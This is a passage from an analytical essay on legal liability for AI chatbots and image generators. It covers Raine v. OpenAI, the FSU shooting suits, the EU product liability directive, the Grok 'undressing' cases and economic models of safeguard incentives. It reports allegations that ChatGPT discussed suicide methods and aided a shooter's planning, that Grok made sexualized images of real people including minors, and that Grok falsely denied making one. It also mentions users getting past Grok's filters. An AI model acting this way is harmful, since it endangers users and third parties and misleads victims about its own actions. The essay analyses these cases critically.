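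The rule is sensible for the classmate example. The developer would be liable if the model it supplied was defective, or if its engineers had helped the app company build a defective app, but not merely because it had published research that the app company used.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their claims include strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him over several months, while OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

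If those figures are correct, OpenAI had a series of warnings about one user. A criminal court would have to decide whether a flag that no employee read counts as anyone's knowledge, but in a negligence case the Raines can simply argue that a reasonable company would have acted on the flags.

In February 2026, a judge of the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The judge paused all twelve cases until a new judge took them over, and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective.

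### The Florida State University shooting

In *Garcia* and *Raine*, the person who died was the user. In April 2025, a gunman killed two men at Florida State University, and neither victim had any part in his conversations with ChatGPT. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities said ChatGPT had given him information about guns, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most victims.

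Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the men, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026. Martin (2026), in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*, quotes her claim that OpenAI "knew this would happen", which is best understood to mean that the company knew in general that somebody would use ChatGPT in this way. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her more specific claim that the company "should have realized" where this user's combination of messages would lead.

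OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also said in a statement quoted in Fox 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity. Joshi answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August, a survivor of the shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

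Florida is acting separately. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a civil investigation of ChatGPT's role in the FSU shooting and then, in April 2026, a criminal one, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). On June 1, the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It accuses both of failing to warn users, and accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court without ruling on the state's claims (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

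#### Foreseeing a class of misuse and foreseeing one user's act

OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plan. That answers Joshi's specific claim but not the general one, because *McCain* requires only that the type of danger be foreseeable. Developers test whether their models will help with violence because they expect some users to ask for such help.

Identifying a particular attacker is much harder. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose ten of them were planning a shooting, and a monitoring system flagged nine of the ten and one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag about 7,000 harmless people along with the nine, so about one flag in 780 would be correct.

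Whether that is good enough depends on what the company would do with a flag. Reporting all 7,000 people to the police would be a serious intrusion, and a court should expect much better evidence before requiring it. Refusing to tell them when a building is busiest would hardly inconvenience them. Foreseeing a class of misuse can therefore be enough to require a refusal, but a duty to report someone to the police needs evidence about that person.

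Joshi's husband might have died even if ChatGPT had refused to answer. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, a refusal might only have delayed him. She would have a better case if ChatGPT combined scattered facts into advice that he could not easily have put together himself.

Courts have required people to warn potential victims, but on much stronger evidence. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The duty depended on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can say it has no such relationship with its users. Joshi can reply that a company's duty to make its product reasonably safe does not require one.

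A shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 may support a stronger claim that the maker had specific knowledge. Michigan Public reports that the alleged attacker had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI banned the account months before the attack. The user then opened another. The ban shows that the company had recognized a problem with this person, but it does not prove that anyone there knew of a planned attack.

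### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. It applies to products marketed after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date in May from December 9. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to update their national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but a substantial software update can count as putting a new product on the market.

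Under the new directive, software is a product whether people download it or use it online, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability.

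#### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules that are meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
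- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. In a technically complex case, a claimant who still finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link after disclosure needs to show only that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

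These rules give a company less reason to avoid collecting information. If the law requires an AI system to keep logs and the system cannot do so, the court must presume that the system is defective. A company that has test results cannot safely withhold them either.

#### The defense for undiscoverable defects

A maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That state includes the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the maker knew. Like *Feldman*, this rule places the burden of proof on the maker, but it is stricter because reasonable research is not enough if better information was accessible.

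The relevant period includes the time when the product remained under the manufacturer's control, so a company that can still update its model has to keep up with new discoveries. Member states may remove the defense for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest, and some may then have a rule close to *Beshada*.

#### Modified and open-source models

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and markets it also becomes a manufacturer. If a company fine-tunes a general image model to undress people and sells the result, it is responsible for the new product. It can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part it did not change. Harmless compression of a model would not normally count as a substantial modification.

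The original developer can remain liable if it supplied a defective component. An injured person can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies can settle between themselves how much each pays.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes an image model for free is exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is liable for its defects. The directive does cover software that costs nothing if users provide personal data in exchange and the supplier uses that data for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

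#### Harms that the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or loss of data they do not use for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health, so a girl who develops depression after classmates share a sexual deepfake of her may have a claim, but one who suffers only humiliation does not. The directive excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. A person who loses a job because of a chatbot's false accusation has to rely on other laws, as does a studio whose character an image model copies.

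### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

Companies object, with good authority, that product liability covers things, not the words and pictures a chatbot produces. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because strict liability would discourage authors from sharing them. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *VI v Krone* (2021), a case about a newspaper health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's new product liability directive also excludes information.

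Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the design of the software. The *Garcia* ruling allows such claims over missing age checks and reporting tools, and the Ninth Circuit itself suggested in *Winter* that software that fails to work as designed might be a product. The reply is less convincing when the alleged defect is a missing content filter, because almost any complaint about a chatbot's words can be restated as a complaint that the maker didn't filter them out. A court would then have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to express.

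That problem is much smaller for sexual images of real children, which the First Amendment does not protect. A court that requires a filter for them does not have to judge the value of anyone's ideas. For text, the distinction between software and information will be hard to draw in Europe too. A chatbot that invents a dangerous medical dose is malfunctioning software, but the harm comes from information that someone reads and believes.

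### Does misuse break the causal chain?

Companies also object that the user's deliberate act, not the product, caused the harm. In *Raine*, OpenAI has argued that Adam misused ChatGPT and broke the company's terms of use. The argument is stronger if the user commits a crime against someone else, because courts often treat an independent crime as the legal cause of the harm.

But a crime does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store clerk sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to fill in the purchase form for him. The man then shot his former girlfriend, and the Florida Supreme Court held that the store could be liable. Similarly, the reason to put a filter in an image app is that some users will try to make illegal pictures, so the pupil's attempt to make one can hardly excuse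 the company for leaving the filter out. The clerk, however, had clear signs that this buyer was dangerous, while a company that serves millions of people usually has no such signs about any one of them.

Under the EU directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective. Companies may still argue that there was no defect, because the directive's introduction describes foreseeable use as including "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and making abuse images is not lawful. But the introduction also gives an example in which someone exploits a product's security flaw, which is often a crime, and the company remains liable for the defective product.

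Some misuse is so unusual that no reasonable design would have prevented it. The company has a much better defense if a pupil needed several days and hundreds of attempts to get past a good filter than if he succeeded at the first try. If the company hosts the app, however, its logs contain those failed attempts. They are its best argument that the misuse was unforeseeable, but the classmate can also use them as evidence that the company should have noticed the pupil.

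## The Grok image cases under each rule

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The episode involved the same three roles as the classmate example, but one corporate group filled two of them because xAI had developed Grok and owned X, which offered the chatbot to its users.

### From the first requests to the restrictions

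Grok arrived on X in December 2024, according to KQED. At first, only paying subscribers could tag the chatbot and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok posted the result as a public reply. In December 2025, X opened image generation to everyone, and users typed requests such as "Remove her clothes". Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, replied "perfect" to a Grok image of himself in a bikini, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). After the press reported that users were making such images of children, he warned that those users would "suffer consequences".

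The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers classified a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X, then scaled up the results. The estimate for children is therefore based on about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000.

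The categories are a bigger source of doubt. The researchers counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized and judged age by appearance. They did not examine the prompts, so they could not tell how many pictures showed real people who had not consented. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition.

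On January 8, xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. Muvija M's *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports that xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users on January 14. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's website, and that guides to bypassing the restrictions circulated openly. By then SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, had told investors that its legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million.

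### What users, X and xAI allegedly knew

The users knew what they were asking for, and many knew the person in the photograph. One plaintiff suing xAI alleges that her father used Grok on pictures of her as a minor. A stepfather allegedly made 7,000 images from one photograph, and reportedly chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models.

X received complaints about altered pictures. A South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on January 2 and found the next day that Grok had put her in a revealing bikini. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, reports her allegation that X refused to remove the picture, which stayed up for three days. More than 100 people saw it. Two other users say they also reported altered pictures in the first days of January.

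The allegations against xAI concern its own choices. According to Lieff Cabraser, xAI marketed a "Spicy Mode" to attract users and instructed the model to assume "good intent" when a request mentioned "teenage" or "girl". Hendrix quotes another published instruction, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless a policy stated otherwise. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

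### The suits against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She says Grok made sexual pictures of her, including one that showed her at 14 in a bikini, and kept making them after she complained. She argues that Grok is defectively designed and a public nuisance. xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

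The South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in California on January 23, with eleven claims including product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and defamation. She argues in the complaint that standard safeguards would have prevented the pictures. She also argues that the January 8 restriction was an attempt to profit from the abuse, because paying subscribers could still make such images.

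Three teenagers from Tennessee filed the case in March. It now has five plaintiffs and also names Stability AI as a defendant. Lieff Cabraser, which represents the plaintiffs, says the man who made the pictures reached xAI's technology through an app on his phone, which may not have been X. The firm alleges that xAI licenses Grok to other companies' apps and runs it for them on xAI's own servers. The man then allegedly traded the pictures for abuse images of other children. The plaintiffs are suing under Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offenses seek damages, as well as a trafficking statute and California law.

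Another proposed class action alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If a plaintiff could prove this, xAI would find it harder to say that it learned of the images only when victims complained. But an automated process could have collected the outputs without anyone looking at them.

Virginia and Oregon sued the Musk companies on November 23 under state consumer protection laws, accusing them of misleading the public about Grok's safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Oregon's attorney general says the companies "knowingly designed" the product without obviously necessary safeguards. To prove deception, the states can compare what the companies told customers with what their employees knew about the safeguards, so the states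 may not need to show that anyone knew about a particular picture.

### xAI's defenses and its suit against a user

xAI blames users. Rankin quotes its statement that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, and that those who try to make such material should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law. xAI also cites its terms, which forbid nudifying real people and sexualizing children, and its enforcement record for 2026, including at least 244 arrests that it attributes to its reports to the national center for missing children.

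In July, xAI sued one of these users, Terry Harwood, in a Texas federal court. xAI's terms contain an indemnity clause, in which users promise to cover the company's losses, and xAI wants Harwood to pay for the suits his alleged victims bring against it. xAI says he got around Grok's safeguards, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

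Techdirt objects that xAI is suing a man for using the tool in a way that xAI had made possible and Musk had promoted. But Musk's joke involved a picture of himself, which is very different from abuse images of children. The indemnity clause does not bind the victims, who can still recover from xAI, and few users could reimburse xAI for a large judgment. Under Texas law, an indemnity also covers a company's own negligence only if the contract specifically says so. If Harwood did have to defeat real safeguards, that may help xAI in his victims' cases, but not in the case of the South Carolina woman, whose picture allegedly came from an ordinary public request.

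### Rulings on names, places and timing

The judge in the California class action let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI then asked him to move the case to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. He refused both requests, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

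Both rulings are procedural. They let the case proceed in California but do not address whether Grok was defective or what anyone at xAI knew. The dispute between xAI and St. Clair has also centered on where she may sue. The rulings on Minnesota's nudification law did not settle xAI's liability either.

### The investigations

The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12. The investigation is still open, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October, after X had closed gaps in its age checks, Ofcom set aside its inquiry into the duties that specifically protect children and focused on illegal content, on which it has not yet made findings.

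The investigation does not cover pictures that people make on Grok's separate website or app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content do not apply to a picture that a chatbot makes for one person. The same request could therefore be covered by the act on X but not on Grok's own site. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has a separate investigation of X and xAI that covers Grok's development and safeguards.

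The European Commission opened proceedings on January 26 and had not reached a decision by December 3. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act and found that none assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right when Grok posts pictures directly on X, but less obvious for Grok's separate website. The EU's new ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the same week as her article, and she doubts that it will achieve much unless regulators enforce the existing rules.

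The French case is criminal. Reuters reported in May that investigating judges had taken charge of it after Musk failed to appear for questioning on April 20. The Paris prosecutor has asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation, which comes before any trial and does not establish guilt.

California's attorney general began investigating in January. The state had not sued by November 23, since Stanciuc describes the Virginia and Oregon suits as the first by US states over the issue.

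### The four standards applied

The table assumes that the main allegations are true and applies American law unless otherwise noted. "Notice" means that the person or company knew of a specific picture or abusive user.

| Standard | Users | X as deployer | xAI as developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal intent | **Likely met**, though some of the pictures may be lawful | **Missing** in the US; French prosecutors suspect complicity | **Contested** |
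| Conscious risk-taking | **Likely met** | **Contested** before January; **likely met** once complaints and press reports arrived | **Contested** before January; **likely met** afterwards |
| Notice | **Likely met** without a complaint, because they saw the picture | **Likely met** for reported pictures; **missing** for others | **Contested** |
| Design defect | **Missing**, because they did not design the product | **Contested** | **Contested** |

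A user can have a clear purpose without committing a crime. Someone who asks for a picture of a stranger in a bikini intends to get that picture, but American laws on sexual deepfakes mostly require nudity or sexual conduct. In the UK, the date of the request also matters, because Ofcom notes that creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, became illegal only on February 6, although sharing one was already a crime.

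Under the recklessness rule, which requires actual awareness of a danger, the companies' position changed in early January. X's earlier assessment that the risk was low suggests carelessness instead. By the time Musk threatened users with consequences, somebody at the top of both companies knew that users were making such pictures. The companies can argue that they responded reasonably by restricting the feature within days. But it remained open to paying users for six more days, and the companies would find it difficult to justify that risk by the value of editing pictures of strangers.

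#### xAI and criminal intent

Under *Smith & Wesson*, knowing that some customers commit crimes is not enough to make a supplier their accomplice. "Spicy Mode" shows that xAI wanted users to make sexual content, but much of that content could be lawful pictures of imaginary adults. The gun designs in that case similarly appealed to lawful buyers.

The alleged instruction about "teenage" and "girl" is stronger evidence, because a careful developer would want those words to trigger extra caution. xAI could answer that people also use both words for adults, including 19-year-olds. Prosecutors would need to find out who wrote the instruction and what that person had seen. If that person knew from tests that the instruction let through sexual pictures of children and kept it anyway, that would be good evidence of recklessness, but it would not prove that they wanted the pictures to exist.

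The January 8 restriction has two plausible explanations. The plaintiffs say xAI turned abuse into a paid service, which would bring the case closer to *Direct Sales*, where the drug company profited by helping a buyer commit more crimes. But a subscription also links each request to a payment card, which could deter offenders and help the police find them. Internal messages from that week would be better evidence of xAI's reasons than either side's arguments. A German prosecutor could establish conditional intent by proving that xAI accepted that users would make the images, even if it didn't want them to.

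#### xAI and notice

The complaints about pictures on X went to X, and American law treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate. The plaintiffs would have to show that X passed the complaints to xAI or that the same people handled safety for both. Either is plausible when one company owns the other and both run the same feature.

xAI certainly had general knowledge by late January, when 35 state attorneys general wrote to demand action. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday called the misuse "all too predictable". A letter about thousands of pictures does not identify any one of them, however.

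The South Carolina woman also complained to Grok. It apologized but denied making the picture and said it could not edit images. Her message presumably reached xAI's servers, though perhaps no employee read it. If none did, a court that required a human reader would find no actual knowledge. It could still find constructive knowledge, since a reasonable company would expect victims to complain to the chatbot that posted the picture.

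The allegation about the stepfather is more specific. xAI reported him to the national center in February, but allegedly sent only the original photograph and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and his internet address. If so, xAI had specific knowledge of this user by February, and it would matter a great deal whether the company let him continue.

Grok generated these pictures and posted them from its own account, so the protections for hosts may not cover them, and some plaintiffs may not need to prove notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty did not yet apply in January.

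#### xAI and design defect

The plaintiffs need to propose a reasonable alternative design, and xAI adopted one on January 14. Under American rules of evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, but may use it to show that the repair was feasible if the company disputes that. xAI would struggle to argue that its restrictions were impractical, since it introduced them within about two weeks of the surge.

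It is less certain that the restrictions would have prevented a particular picture. The guides Clubic describes suggest that a determined user could have bypassed them. But the South Carolina woman's picture allegedly came from a simple public request, which even a basic filter should have caught. The class action therefore has a stronger causation argument than a victim of someone like Harwood would, if he did defeat the safeguards.

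The type of picture also matters. xAI could plausibly argue that the First Amendment protects some pictures of adults in swimwear, but not that it protects sexual images of real children. Emotional harm from a swimwear picture may also be harder to prove. On this point, the Tennessee teenagers have a stronger claim than the adults in the January class action.

### An independent deployer with downloaded weights

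Suppose X had been an independent company that downloaded Grok's weights, ran them on its own servers, wrote the model's instructions and advertised "Spicy Mode" itself. Much of the responsibility would then move from the developer to X as the deployer, but the users' position would be the same.

| Cell that changes | Grok on X | Independent deployer with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, criminal intent | **Missing** | **Contested**, because the deployer wrote the instructions and the advertising |
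| Developer, criminal intent | **Contested** | **Missing**, unless it promoted the model for abuse |
| Developer, conscious risk-taking | **Likely met** from January | **Contested**, and limited to what it knew when it released the weights |
| Developer, notice | **Contested** | **Missing**, unless someone writes to the developer directly |

The design-defect cells would remain contested, but over different features. The deployer would have to defend its instructions and its lack of filters. The developer would have to defend only the weights, for example if it had left sexual images in the training data. The developer could no longer close the user's account or block the next request, even if a victim wrote to it.

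The app in the Tennessee case falls between these two situations. It allegedly belonged to another company, but it sent requests to xAI's servers. xAI may never have received complaints about the app, but it could have screened and refused each request, so xAI's other cells in the table are similar to those for Grok on X.

An independent deployer may also be hard to reach. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, though it found live manipulated images of only eight. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification app beside their biography or portrait. If the app's owner arranged such a page, it is strong evidence of purpose and probably settles the question of the deployer's intent. But many of these sites are small and operate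 from abroad, so finding the owner may be harder than proving intent.

Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban on nudification apps to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. Such a rule could more easily apply to the company that builds an app from the weights than to the developer who released them. Applying it to the developer would mean judging the decision to release the weights.

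## How each knowledge rule changes spending on safeguards

A company such as xAI chooses the size of its safety team before any victim sues, and the damages it expects to pay are one reason to make the team larger. Economists therefore treat a liability rule as a price on harm and ask whether it leads a company to buy the safeguards that are worth their cost.

### A model with invented figures

Suppose users of an image service would make 1,000 harmful images a year, and each image does $20,000 of harm. For $1 million a year, the company can audit its traffic and learn how users obtain these images. It needs the audit's findings to design a filter that costs $4 million a year and stops 80% of the images.

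The audit and filter are worth buying because together they cost $5 million and prevent $16 million of harm. The 200 images that still get through do $4 million of harm, so the total cost to everyone falls from $20 million to $9 million. How much the company itself pays depends on the rule.

| Rule | Company's cost with audit and filter | Company's cost with neither | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
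| Strict liability | $9 million | $20 million | Audit and filter |
| Negligence, if reasonable care means having both | $5 million | $20 million | Audit and filter |
| Actual knowledge, if the audit counts as knowledge of what slips through | $9 million | Nothing | Neither |
| Purpose | $5 million | Nothing | Neither |

Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the cheapest for society. Under negligence, it pays nothing for the last 200 images because it took reasonable care, but it would owe $20 million if it had not. Under the actual-knowledge rule, a company that never audits its model owes nothing because it has no knowledge of the images. If it does run an audit, it pays for the audit, the filter and the 200 images it now knows about.

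That result depends on a court treating the audit as knowledge of images nobody has seen. If the law requires knowledge of each particular image, the audit creates no liability, and the comparison is $5 million against zero. The law then no longer discourages the company from auditing, though it still gives the company no reason to do so.

A purpose requirement has the same effect. Since *Cox*, copyright law has roughly required purpose for claims that a service helped its users infringe. The difference between $5 million and $9 million matters if a company has business reasons to audit. Suppose advertisers would pay $6 million more a year for a safer service. The company would then buy the audit and filter under a purpose rule, where they cost it $5 million, but not under a rule that turned its findings into liability and raised the cost to $9 million.

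Under a constructive-knowledge rule, a company no longer benefits from not knowing. If a reasonable company would have run the audit, a court can hold a company that skipped it liable for what it would have revealed, so doing nothing again costs $20 million. A willful-blindness rule has a narrower effect because it requires a deliberate step, such as cancelling an audit.

### Care, activity and information

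Strict liability and negligence both lead the company in the model to buy the filter, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to offer the service. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained why with the example of drivers. Under negligence, drivers take care but drive too much, because they don't pay for the accidents that careful driving still causes. Under strict liability, they pay for those accidents too, so they also consider whether a trip is worth the risk.

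Suppose the image service earns $7 million a year before safety costs. Under negligence, the company spends $5 million on care, makes a $2 million profit and leaves victims with $4 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for that harm and would lose $2 million, so it would close the service or remove the features that cause the most harm. If the $7 million reflects what the service is worth to its users, closing it is the right result, because care and harm together cost $9 million.

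This advantage of strict liability is smaller for free apps. A business that charges for its product can pass the cost of harm on to customers, who then buy less. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, found that consumers use a platform the same amount under both rules if the victims are bystanders and network effects are strong enough for the platform to charge consumers nothing. The classmate is a bystander, and many image apps are free.

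Shavell's argument about driving assumes the risk is known. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) considers a company that must first decide whether to investigate the risk. Under strict liability, the company has the right incentive to investigate, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it understood the risk. Under negligence, the result depends on how courts define carelessness. If courts blame companies only for ignoring risks they knew about, companies have the same reason to stay ignorant as under an actual-knowledge rule. If courts also treat the failure to investigate as careless, the company faces the $20 million bill again.

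Courts may find the second approach hard to apply, because they must judge whether research that nobody did would have been worthwhile. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, points out that, perversely, a company that begins to investigate a risk may create the only evidence that it could have reduced that risk. If the image company's engineers propose an audit in writing and the managers reject it, plaintiffs will use the proposal as evidence against the company.

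Insurance can also discourage a company from learning about its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, modeled people who do not know whether an accident they cause would do great or little damage. Until they find out, they can buy insurance at a price based on the average. If they investigate, they may learn that they are in the dangerous group and must pay more. Some would therefore refuse the information even if it were free. The result depends on people disliking risk, so it probably fits a small app company better than OpenAI.

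### When few victims reach court

Many victims of sexual deepfakes never sue, and some cannot tell whom to sue. If only one harmful image in five leads to a successful claim, the company's expected cost per image falls from $20,000 to $4,000.

| Rule | One in five reaches court: audit and filter | One in five reaches court: neither | Damages multiplied by five: audit and filter | Damages multiplied by five: neither |
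|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5.8 million | $4 million | $9 million | $20 million |
| Negligence | $5 million | $4 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Actual knowledge | $5.8 million | Nothing | $9 million | Nothing |

Strict liability and negligence now fail too, because compensating the few victims who sue costs less than protecting all victims. With these figures, strict liability works only if more than about 31% of harmful images reach court, and negligence only if more than 25% do.

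The standard remedy is to raise damages. Shavell (2008) states in *Liability for Accidents* that a court should award 1/*q* times the harm, where *q* is the chance that the injurer will be held liable. If that chance is one in five, the award in the model is five times the harm, or $100,000 per image. The company's expected bill is then the same as if every victim had sued. Multiplying damages has no effect under the actual-knowledge rule, because the amount being multiplied is zero.

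Some American statutes already set damages regardless of the size of the loss. Masha's Law, which the Tennessee teenagers are using against xAI, lets a victim claim $150,000 instead of proving actual losses. The effect is similar to adjusting damages for the chance of being caught, though Congress did not derive the sum that way.

Larger awards make no difference to a company that can't pay them. If the image company has only $3 million, it can lose no more than that in court, so it will not spend $5 million on safety. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem and lists several responses, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation, criminal liability and extending liability to someone else who has control over the injurer.

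### Abusive users who cannot pay

The pupil who made the picture of his classmate probably can't afford to compensate her. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies what a platform does in that situation. In the paper's basic model, the platform charges each participant for access, some participants are harmful, and the platform can find and block them only by paying for audits. If the harmful participants could pay for the damage they do, holding them liable would keep them away, and the platform would not need to be liable. If they can't pay for the damage and the platform is not liable either, it admits them and does no auditing, because they pay for access.

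Making the platform liable gives it a reason to audit, but Hua and Spier find that it should often pay for less than the full harm. Suppose a platform charges $20 for a picture, the most an honest customer will pay. An abuser values a picture at $30 and causes $50 of harm with it on average. If the abuser's gain counts, each of these pictures costs society $20. A platform that had to pay the full $50 would lose $30 on each after keeping its fee, so it would spend too much on catching abusers. If it had to pay $40, it would lose $20, the same as society.

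This argument is hard to accept for abuse images, because it counts the abuser's enjoyment as a benefit. If that enjoyment has no value, each picture costs society the full $50, and even a platform with full liability has too little reason to prevent it. Partial liability makes more sense for copyright, since a fan's enjoyment of a picture of Chewbacca does have value.

The example also casts doubt on higher prices as a safeguard. If abusers value a service more than honest customers do, a price rise drives away the honest ones first. This is reason to doubt that the price of a subscription for Grok's image feature deterred many abusers.

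Hua and Spier find less need for liability in shops such as Amazon, where the buyer bears the risk and can refuse to buy. If buyers understand the risk and can see how well the platform checks its sellers, cautious buyers can give it a reason to check. The classmate never used the app and so had no chance to refuse the risk.

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, conclude more broadly that economics does not justify giving platforms wide protection from liability, partly because automated monitoring has become feasible. That is a good argument against complete immunity, but it does not settle whether liability should depend on knowledge, carelessness or neither.

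### What the model leaves out

A real filter would block some lawful pictures, which the model leaves out, and the loss could outweigh the benefit. The audit and filter save $11 million in total, so if each lawful picture is worth a dollar to its user, blocking 11 million of them would cancel the gain. For a service that makes a billion pictures a year, that is a false-alarm rate of only 1.1%.

Whether the company cares about blocking legitimate pictures depends on how it earns money. Hua and Spier find that false alarms can justify more liability, because a platform that loses revenue when it blocks honest customers is reluctant to block anyone. This reasoning holds if the fee reflects what the customer loses. If the app is free, the company may lose a few cents by refusing a medical illustrator who loses an afternoon's work, and heavy liability will then lead it to refuse too much.

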